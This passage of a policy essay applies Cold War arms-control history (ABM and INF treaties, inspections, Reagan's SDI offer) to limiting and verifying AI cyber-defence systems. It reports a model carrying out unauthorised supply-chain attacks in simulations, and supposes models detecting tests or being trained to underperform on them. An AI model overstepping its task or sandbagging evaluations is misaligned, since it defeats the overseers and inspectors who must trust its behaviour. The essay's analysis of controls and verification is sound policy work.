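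The two sides compromised in September 1997, in agreements that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also signed. Three kilometres per second became a dividing line instead of a cap. Slower systems complied with the treaty automatically if they were tested only against targets with speeds up to 5 kilometres per second and ranges up to 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to faster systems, but each government would judge for itself whether those systems complied with the rest of the treaty.

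The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) also banned regional interceptors based in space. No speed limit could have separated regional from strategic defence here, because a strategic missile spends longer above the atmosphere than a regional one. A space weapon that could hit a regional missile could therefore hit a strategic one more easily.

The *Agreement on Confidence-Building Measures* (1997) helped each side check the other's activities. Each government had to give ten days' notice before launching an interceptor at a ballistic target, and say where both missiles would be launched from. Every year it had to report details such as the number of launchers in a battalion, the top speed its interceptors had reached and the power of its radars. It also promised not to deploy these systems in numbers or places that would pose a "realistic threat" to the other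 side's nuclear forces.

### Why the limits did not last

American conservatives thought the agreements gave away too much. *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* (Spring, 1998) argued that the ABM Treaty had expired with the Soviet Union, and that the administration was reviving it and extending it to regional defences. It also argued that the new rules would make American systems less capable and more expensive, and that four former Soviet republics could outvote the United States on how to interpret them. Others feared that Washington would "dumb down" its weapons to avoid long arguments with Moscow.

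Some supporters of arms control made the opposite complaint, that the limits were too weak. An interceptor's performance declines gradually as targets get faster, so one that can hit a target moving at 5 kilometres per second does not suddenly fail at 7. They also thought the promise to avoid a "realistic threat" was weaker than the treaty, which forbade giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile.

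The agreements never took effect. President Clinton planned to submit them to the Senate after Russia ratified START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. Russia did so in spring 2000 and approved the 1997 agreements too. By then the United States wanted a larger change to the ABM Treaty. In January 2000 it had proposed an amendment to allow a limited national defence with a site in Alaska. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate never gave its consent, and efforts to bring the package into force ended in 2002.

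The ABM Treaty continued to restrain the United States almost to the end. In July 2001 a Pentagon review found that planned tests could violate it, and officials promised to change or postpone the tests if necessary. That December President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying the country needed to find out whether a workable defence was possible. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

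President Putin called the US decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a "mistake" but said that it did not threaten Russia, which could already get through any missile defence. Russia abandoned START II the day after the withdrawal took effect. The first Alaskan silos were due in 2004, so Moscow had well over two years' warning before the first interceptors. The treaty had lasted thirty years, including the worst years of the 1980s, and it ended when one side decided that new dangers made the limit too risky to keep. The builder of a stabilization system could easily reach the same decision.

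### Four ways an AI limit could fail

Missile defence had an advantage that AI may lack, since the gap between 5 and 7 kilometres per second lay between two real groups of missiles. An AI limit has to pass four tests:

- **Dual use:** could the sender still attack while obeying the limit?
- **Retraining:** could the sender remove the limit by training the model further?
- **Successor models:** would the limit still work on the next model?
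- **Deceiving the trigger:** if the system may act only under certain conditions, could someone fake them?

| Limit | Dual use | Retraining | Successor models | Deceiving the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling on compute** | Weak against hacking, better against weapons research | Strong if it covers all training | Weakens as software improves | No trigger |
| **Narrow task** | Strong for monitoring, weak for finding flaws | Strong only if enforced outside the model | Same controls can carry over | Operator can misdescribe the task |
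| **Home networks only** | Strong against direct attack | Strong if enforced outside the model | Same controls can carry over | Foreign machines can pass as domestic |
| **No attack knowledge** | Weak | Weak | Weak | No trigger |
| **Respect for sovereignty** | Depends on the exceptions | Weak | Each model needs it again | Operator can lie about the target |
| **Limits built into chips** | Weak, since a chip cannot tell what a calculation is for | Strong | Strong until unrestricted chips arrive | Forged or stolen licences |
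| **Active shield** | Strong against a first strike, weak if the rival relies on retaliation | Strong only if built into hardware | Must be rebuilt or checked | Staged attack |

### Removing knowledge of attacks

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that by 4 November it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test of how well its models could exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

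The removal raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but this reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. It does not seem to have made the model much less useful, because the released version came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. As a hard limit, then, the removal keeps the defence working but leaves most of the feared ability in place.

Reducing the system's hacking ability further would probably damage the defence, because repairing software requires the same programming skill and autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, thinks hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of improvements in both, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

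Anyone who has Kimi's weights can also try to teach the model what Moonshot left out by retraining it, and Moonshot cannot recall the weights. A sender that kept its weights secret would prevent strangers from retraining its model, but it could still do so itself without the rival seeing.

### Respect for sovereignty in a model's rules

Developers publish specifications for how their models should behave, and Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications. A rule might require the model to refuse to break into, disable or manipulate another state's government, armed forces or essential services, no matter who gives the order.

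The rule would hinder some legitimate defensive work. For example, shutting down a rogue AI on foreign servers without permission would violate the host country's sovereignty. A narrow exception could allow the shutdown if the host country consents. A general exception for emergencies would be convenient but easy to abuse, because whoever controls the system could declare an emergency whenever they wanted to attack.

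The model also has only the information its operator gives it. An official could describe a foreign ministry's network as a copy built for training, and a model that would have refused to attack the real network might then do so. The model could require proof that the network's owner had agreed to the test, but a government might be able to forge it.

The institute's latest results show how much depends on which version of a model the sender uses. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The network had strong security controls and no planted way in,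 but it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. But a developer that can switch off safeguards for a test can also do so for its government. A sovereignty rule in a published specification would therefore reassure a rival only if the rival could confirm that the stabilization system ran the version with the rule.

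The results also support Russia's argument from the 1990s that a weapon may work against targets nobody has tested it on. OpenAI's models found routes into the network that its designers had not planned. A promise never to practise on copies of a rival's power stations would make an attack less reliable, but it would not show that the system could not carry one out.

### Narrow tasks and home networks

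The sender can limit what the model can reach instead of relying on it to refuse. For instance, a monitoring system could receive copies of network records through a data diode, a device that passes information in only one direction. The model would then have no connection through which to attack, however skilled it was at hacking. A separate repair system could write patches but not install them. Staff would do that after checking them.

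Telling a model to stick to its task is much weaker protection than physical barriers. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software from one of its suppliers. If a model might do this on its own, an honest sender has its own reasons to want physical barriers.

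The barriers slow the defence. Staff may need hours to approve a patch, while an attacker using AI may need only minutes. The sender could let the system act instantly in a few harmless ways, such as disconnecting an infected machine, and require approval for everything else.

A geographic limit would confine the system to networks in the sender's own country and in countries that had invited it. All its traffic could pass through gateways that block any other destination. Like the treaty's rule about radars, this limit does not depend on the sender's purpose. But unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, a forbidden connection is invisible to satellites and takes seconds to set up. The rival might first learn of it from an intrusion into its own networks, with no time left to respond. The sender could make a breach slower by building the system so that its only cables to the outside world run through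 the gateways. The sender would then have to rebuild part of the site before it could make a forbidden connection.

Attackers can exploit the boundary as well. A foreign group could make its traffic look domestic by taking over a computer in the sender's country, and a sender could register a server at home that secretly forwards commands abroad. The gateways would have to check where traffic ends up, which is often difficult.

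### Ceilings on compute and limits built into chips

A ceiling on compute would limit hacking less effectively than the cap of 100 interceptors limited missile defence. The interceptor cap separated a small defence from a large one because stopping thousands of warheads takes many interceptors, but hacking is cheap. The institute put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into its hardest network at $168. At that price, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000, although real networks have defenders and some would be much harder. A ceiling low enough to prevent attacks on that scale would also shut down any serious defence.

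A ceiling would do more against the slower route to a decisive strategic advantage, in which a sender runs vast numbers of AI researchers to invent new weapons or build a much stronger model. As with chips in escrow, the ceiling could apply only to compute used for training and weapons research, not defence. Better software would let the sender do more with the same compute, so the ceiling would have to come down over time.

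Patell and Guest also consider hardware mechanisms that would stop a sender from building AI systems with certain abilities. For example, a chip might be unable to join a cluster above an agreed size, or might stop running large training jobs unless it received a new licence every month. The sender could not remove such a limit by retraining a model, because the limit would apply to the retraining too.

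This comes closest to the treaty's limits on radars. To escape, the sender would have to defeat the protection on a large number of chips or obtain that many without it, and either could take many months. The estimate depends on how many unrestricted chips the sender already owns, and a sender that had spent years buying them might need no time. A rival would have to assume that some are hidden.

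An honest sender would worry about who issues the licences. An enemy that stole the digital keys could issue false licences to itself, or withhold real ones and halt the sender's work. If the licences covered only large training runs, the theft could delay the sender's next model but would not switch off its defences.

### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler used the term "active shield" for a defensive system with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use for attack. An active shield for networks might be able to block traffic and isolate machines only after detecting an intrusion. One for missiles might use interceptors with too short a range to reach anyone else's territory. Patell and Guest class active shields among their more speculative measures, which partly depend on technologies that do not yet exist.

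Even a perfect active shield would alarm a rival that relies on nuclear retaliation, as SDI alarmed Moscow. The ABM Treaty had dealt with this problem by limiting the size of each side's missile defenses, and an active shield against missiles would need a similar cap.

The conditions that allow the shield to act are its other weak point. Suppose it has three independent sensors. Each detects a real attack 90% of the time, and a forger has a 20% chance of fooling each one. If all three must agree, the forger succeeds less than 1% of the time, but the shield responds to only 73% of real attacks. If two are enough, the shield responds to about 97% of real attacks, but the forger succeeds about 10% of the time.

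These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. A sender that owned all three could stage an attack on itself and fool them together, so at least one should be outside its control. Limiting what a false alarm can trigger also helps. A forged alarm could start a war if the shield can strike back at the supposed attacker, but it would cause only a local nuisance if the shield can do no more than disconnect machines in the sender's own country.

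### Keeping limits up to date

AI limits would go out of date much faster than the rules of thumb for missile tests, which took about twenty years to do so. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate the length grows almost sixfold in a year. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulated attack from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two models could reliably break into a much harder network.

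A limit could therefore apply to each model separately. The sender would have to show that a new model met the limits before adding it to its stabilization system, and would keep the old one in service until then. But a rival with an unlimited right to object could leave the sender with obsolete defences while attackers got better models. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download, which were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber skills in 2025, were catching up. A fixed period for objections, perhaps 30 days, would give the rival time to examine the model without weakening the defence too much.

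The right to withdraw also needs care. Six months' notice was enough under the ABM Treaty because a missile shield takes years to build. At the estimated rate of AI progress, the length of task that models can handle would more than double in six months, and the sender could spend that time preparing everything the limit forbade. An AI agreement could bar the sender from starting to remove the physical barriers until the notice period ended.

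## Letting outsiders inspect

A satellite can show which way a radar faces, but not whether a stabilization system is connected to foreign networks or which rules its models follow. To check such limits, the rival needs inspectors inside the sender's buildings. They have to establish that the sender's declared systems match its descriptions and that it has no important undeclared systems.

Declared systems are much easier to check than undeclared ones because inspectors can take a sample. Suppose the sender lists a million AI chips, with a serial number and location for each. If 1% of the entries are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Inspectors can't sample chips that aren't on the list. They have to search the country for them, and if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

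Inspectors who check only what a state declares can be badly misled, as they were in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities and reported no serious problem. After the war, inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at the same research centre the agency had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules, which give its inspectors wider access in states that agree to them.

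*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared AI work into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for everything known data centres do, and rule out secret data centres and large scattered collections of chips. A forbidden project could be in a disguised warehouse, or in a data centre the inspectors visit every month, on chips that are supposed to be running a customer service chatbot.

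### From Open Skies to the INF Treaty

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the plan, known as Open Skies, as espionage. Moscow also had more to lose, because Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about America from its newspapers and published maps, while secrecy helped them hide how few long-range bombers they had. A year later the United States began flying spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission.

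Inspections were also an obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 Washington wanted about seven visits a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests and banned only those in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was the breakthrough for on-site inspection. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the banned missiles were smaller and travelled on vehicles that could move at night, so each side needed inspectors on the ground.

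Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support sites. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, a step called the baseline inspection. They then watched crews blow up, burn or crush the missiles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

Each side could also make short-notice visits to listed sites, including those the other had closed. The limit was 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors announced their arrival in the country at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to get them there.

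The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviet Union was still allowed to build the longer-range SS-25 there, and part of the SS-25 closely resembled part of the SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked everything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an imaging device to look inside some containers. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), American negotiators had wanted a sensor that would show whether a missile was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the American Pershing II missile.

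Inspectors could do little to find undeclared missiles because they had no right to visit unlisted sites. The treaty relied on satellites and spies for that. Its total ban also helped, because a single sighting would prove a violation, which it would not if the treaty had allowed 100 missiles. A secret force would also need bases, crews and test flights, any of which might give it away.

This protection was imperfect. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned type, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union had left these missiles off its list and said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. The inspections ended in 2001 as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

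### Why governments refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman argue that even governments that plan to comply have a good reason to refuse inspections, because an inspection that can reveal cheating may also reveal targets and secrets. An agreement has to give inspectors enough access to catch cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack, and often no level of access does both.

Their model gives a condition for a state to keep its promise not to arm. Without the discounting of future gains, it is

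(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 2 and has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period. The weapon would be worth 100 to the state, and the agreement can offer at most 20 as a reward for compliance. Cheating is then worth 8, which is 10% of 100 minus the cost of the programme. If τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss from being caught is 2 + 18τ. The state keeps its promise only if τ is at least a third. If satellites would detect only a tenth of these attempts, the agreement needs inspectors.

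But inspections can also increase what the inspecting state would gain by attacking. Suppose the agreement is worth 60 to that state and an attack would be worth 50. Inspections thorough enough to detect a third of attempts might also reveal where to strike, raising the value of an attack to 65. The inspecting state would then be tempted to attack, and the other state, foreseeing this, would refuse inspections. If better-designed inspections raise the value of an attack only to 55, both sides can accept them.

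The INF negotiators faced this problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but American officials later decided they could not accept these themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In 1986 they turned to narrower inspections, with access to only one production plant. They knew Moscow could hide some violations under this plan but thought it would reveal enough. The Soviet leadership, meanwhile, had concluded that its generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet military power.

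Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even though, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had no forbidden weapons programmes to hide. Most of the disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security, which had also concealed the earlier weapons programmes. Saddam had good reason to worry, since the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war. A rival should therefore be wary of treating a refused inspection as proof of hostile intent, especially if the rival has been trying to sabotage the sender's programme.

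Governments can avoid the problem if they limit only what they can see from outside. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers capped their numbers of large warships without inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, since a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors might have watched the factories, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how few military supplies it had. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones.

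A very large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide, but a change to the software inside it is easier to hide than a change to an aircraft factory. An inspector who examined a stabilization system's software might learn how it recognises intruders, which flaws its owner has not repaired, and which cables to cut. A spy with enough access could also copy a model, whereas inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could not have taken an SS-25 with them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that there is little difference between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get ahead.

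### How inspectors could check AI

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sources that rely on people need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

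| Method | Works now | Still being developed |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting chips and data centres** | Checks on declared sites; comparison with sales records | A reliable total that includes smuggled and home-made chips |
| **Power meters and satellites** | Spotting very large sites; measuring a building's total power use | Sensors that both sides trust; working out from power use what the chips are doing |
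| **Records of training runs** | Reading a developer's logs and interviewing its staff | Repeating parts of a run on trusted machines; detecting faked data |
| **Tests in a secure facility** | Measuring what a declared model can do | Showing that the same model is in service, without exposing it |
| **Cryptographic and hardware proofs** | Basic security features in some chips; a costly prototype that proves which model gave an answer | Affordable proofs for routine use; chips and monitoring devices that resist tampering |

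Inspectors would probably start by counting chips, much as the INF inspectors started with a list of missiles. Only a few factories in the world make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record what leaves them, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, and compare the total with what each country declares. Chips already sold are harder to count, and smugglers have moved some of them across borders. If a country has two million chips and the count is accurate to 1%, 20,000 could be missing, which is enough for a serious secret project.

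Satellites can help find the largest sites. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a data centre with 100,000 chips uses 150 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. One with 5,000 chips uses only 7.5 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a useful supplement. The images give little evidence of what a site is for. AI Frontiers gives the example of the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and mistaking this for a rush towards superintelligence. It also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised Washington in January 2025 because better methods had let its developers use much less hardware than American companies.

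Power meters can reveal unexplained work inside a declared data centre. Suppose a site's power use suggests that it did about 95 units of computing in a month, but the sender declared only 80. The sender would then have to explain the other 15. This check needs meters that the sender cannot alter and a good model of how much power each kind of work should use. Researchers don't yet have such a model.

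Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating parts of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies at random, rerun the training between them with the declared data and code, and see whether the result matches the later copy. A sender might still prepare data or code that passes the check while hiding what the run was really for. The inspectors would also need their own computers, guarded by both sides, because the sender would not want its data to leave and the rival would not trust a result from the sender's machines.

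It is also unclear which facts about training matter most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for a rule that directly requires systems to be safe, because the science of AI safety is too immature to support one. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors might confirm that a sender obeyed a technical rule without showing that the rule addressed the danger.

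Testing the finished model addresses the rival's fears more directly. The sender could load the model onto computers with no outside connection, and the inspectors could bring tests for hacking or weapons design. Only the agreed scores would leave the building. Outside evaluators already do much of this. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

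A test for a rival would be harder to run, because the sender might train the model to do badly on it or deploy a different one afterwards. The model might also detect the test and behave differently.

Cryptography might prevent that last trick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype the company released in November 2026. A model's owner commits to the model in advance by publishing a kind of digital fingerprint of it, and can then prove that a particular response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Their overhead is still very high, at 70 to 95 times according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

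At that overhead, proving one response in a hundred would add 70–95% to the cost of running the model. If inspectors chose which responses to have proved at random, after the sender had recorded them all, they would have a 99% chance of catching a sender that had used a model other than the declared one for 500 responses. But the proofs would not show whether the declared model was harmless or reveal anything about models the sender ran elsewhere.

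Hardware could let the rival check more of the sender's work. Some chips can already confirm that they started with approved software, and can protect data while they process it. A future version could keep a secure record of every job, but the rival would have to trust the company that made the chip. Alternatively, separate devices that both sides had examined could read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) mentions hardware that would automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code. A skilled team should try to defeat such devices before anyone relies on them, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends for inspection systems generally.

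For now, reports from insiders may be the best way to find an undeclared project. If 200 people know about one and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is only 18%, and lower if the sender picks them for their loyalty. This method may become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

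### How many inspections are enough

Suppose the rival suspects that the sender has a hidden data centre, and that each inspection has a 20% chance of finding it if it exists. Ten independent inspections would then have about an 89% chance of finding it, because the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Inspection works only if the sender doesn't choose where the inspectors go. If it picks eight of the ten sites, it will pick places where there is nothing to find. Only the other two inspections can then succeed, and the overall chance of finding anything falls to 36%. If the sender picks all ten, the inspectors will find nothing, however carefully they look.

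On the same figures, if the rival initially thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden site, ten clean inspections at places it had chosen would lower that estimate to about 4%. If the sender had chosen eight of the ten places, the estimate would fall only to about 22%, and if the sender had chosen all ten, the rival would have no reason to change it.

Inspections also have to be independent, so that no single obstacle can make them all fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the sender put its hidden data centre on a military base that inspectors cannot enter. Ten inspections elsewhere would then find it about 62% of the time, and even a thousand would find it no more than 70% of the time. A rival would gain more from access to a few bases than from many more visits to ordinary buildings. The sender would resist giving access to bases most strongly, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.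 Their example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

Warning time matters more for AI than it did for missiles. A crew could not clear a missile base in nine hours, but an operator can stop a forbidden job and delete the model in minutes. If advance warning cuts the chance that a visit finds a violation from 20% to 5%, ten visits will find it only 40% of the time. Devices that keep a continuous record would help, as long as the inspected party could not edit the record before the inspectors arrived.

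Even good inspections may be slow to find a violation. If inspectors visit once a month and have a 20% chance of finding it each time, they would take five months on average. That is much too long if the sender can break the limit by retraining a model.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The closest thing so far to a deep inspection of an AI developer was METR's review of Anthropic, done with the company's cooperation. Anthropic gave METR what it called employee-like access, and a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse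 the data.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This would matter to a rival because faster research makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely.

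The public learned the conclusion but little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already explained that some safety information was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so the company would let evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. This is a small-scale version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

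METR did keep the valuable right to reveal that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on the removed material. A treaty could give inspectors the same right, so that they could keep a secret while still disclosing how much it mattered to their conclusions.

METR's access also showed that a company's public account can be misleadingly calm compared with its private one. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company was less certain and considered it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's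 July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

The assessment also provided information about undeclared internal models, which a developer uses but has not announced. Brinsa considers the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful facts METR saw. A company can use a model internally for months, including to help build its successor, while outsiders still think the previous model is the latest. A rival that watched only product launches would keep underestimating the sender. An agreement should therefore require the sender to declare a model when its staff start using it, even if it never goes on sale.

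Anthropic had invited METR in and could refuse individual requests, and METR was not looking for a hidden project. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. This was reasonable for its purpose, but it makes the assessment evidence of how well an outsider can check a cooperative company, with little bearing on whether one could catch a government that wants to cheat.

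### Who would inspect for Washington and Beijing

METR would probably not satisfy China, because it is an American organisation and Chinese officials could not check the evidence behind its conclusions. Government bodies such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain have more authority and access to classified information, but China would see them as working for its rivals. The United States would object to a Chinese institute for the same reason.

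In principle, a neutral inspector could solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe by seeing everything and telling the rival only whether the sender was complying. But both governments would have to believe that the inspector would report a violation honestly and that neither of them could plant spies in it. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq for spying makes it hard to believe that spies could be kept out. Hackers are also already interested in AI evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

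A new international agency would also take time. In December 1953, Eisenhower proposed the agency that became the IAEA, and it began work in 1957. Given President Trump's opposition to global regulation, an agency with real powers over American companies looks unlikely for now.

Under the INF Treaty, each side inspected the other using its own officials, whose reports it trusted, rather than a neutral inspector. The treaty limited what those officials could see. A similar arrangement may be the best starting point for AI. Chinese inspectors could visit an agreed American data centre and American inspectors a Chinese one, perhaps with technicians from a country both accept, such as Singapore. They would bring no electronics of their own. A device that both governments helped design would check one fact, such as whether the cables led only to approved gateways, and display the same result to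 everyone in the room.

Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the device. They could build 20 identical copies and let the visitors take apart ten chosen at random before using any of the others. If the hosts had altered two of the 20, the visitors would have a 76% chance of finding at least one. The hosts should be allowed to do the same, since a device that secretly copied their data would be just as dangerous to them.

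## Giving rivals access to the defensive system

Inspectors can show a rival what a stabilization system does, but the system still protects only the sender. The sender could go further and let the rival benefit from it too. In the earlier example from Patell and Guest's game, the rival could tolerate a 30% chance of exploitation. If a share in the defence halved the rival's losses from exploitation, the rival could tolerate a 60% chance.

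The sender can share at least five different things.

| What the sender shares | How the rival's position changes | What this could reveal or arm |
|---|---|---|
| **The protection itself**, such as software repairs | Safer at once, and keeps what it has received | A repair shows where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who has not installed it |
| **Warnings and threat data** | Learns of attacks sooner, but has to trust the sender's account | What the sender's sensors can and cannot see |
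| **Use of the model through a controlled service** | Can repair its own systems until the sender cuts it off | The sender sees the rival's code, and the rival can train its own model on the answers |
| **The model's weights** | Has an independent copy for good | Everything the model can do, including attack |
| **Joint control over activation** | Can stop the system from acting against it | How the system works, and how to block it |

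As a compromise, the sender could offer a controlled service, which would let it keep the model and watch for abuse. But the rival would see risks in using it. A ministry that uploaded its code for repair would show the sender where it was weak, and if the rival came to depend on the service, the sender could cut off access in a crisis.

Joint control carries a different risk, because either side could leave the other unprotected by withholding its consent. From 1959 to 1963, American Thor missiles in Britain could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Requiring two keys suits a weapon that nobody wants to fire in a hurry, but it is a poor fit for a defence that both sides rely on. The two sides could instead let the system protect both of them by default, and require both keys only to expand what the system is allowed to do.

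### Reagan's offer to share SDI

During the 1984 election campaign, Reagan offered to share SDI technology with the Soviet Union once it worked, according to a text from the CIA (September 1985). The State Department released many of the internal papers about the offer only in August 2025. James Graham Wilson (2025), the historian who compiled them, argues in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* that they confirm how deeply Reagan loathed nuclear weapons.

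The papers also show that Reagan understood the security dilemma he was creating. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces his June 1986 guidance to his advisers, in which he wrote that the Soviets "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage". He wanted to counter this fear with a new proposal, under which both sides would continue their research and invite each other to watch their tests. Neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed to cut ballistic missiles, and deployment would then keep pace with the cuts. Once tests had shown that a system worked, its owner would share it.

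Some of Reagan's officials valued the idea of sharing SDI mainly as a way to protect the programme. At a White House meeting in September 1985, the CIA's director, William Casey, said the main problem with refusing to give up SDI was making the refusal acceptable to the public. He thought offering to share it might be the best way to do that, according to his record in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of a Meeting*. In a covering note, he described the president's idea as keeping "a free hand" while assuring other countries that they would get a working system.

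A few weeks later, a CIA official sent Casey a paper he had written with George Keyworth, the White House science adviser. According to the Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, they had left out a paragraph on joint-control technology because it would "confuse and divert the reader", and the official called the plan "a political proposal". In May 1986 the White House asked the CIA to help study how sharing could work. The CIA's *Sharing SDI* (1986) includes a reply advising Casey to send a technical expert and someone with the "political savvy to watch out for your interests".

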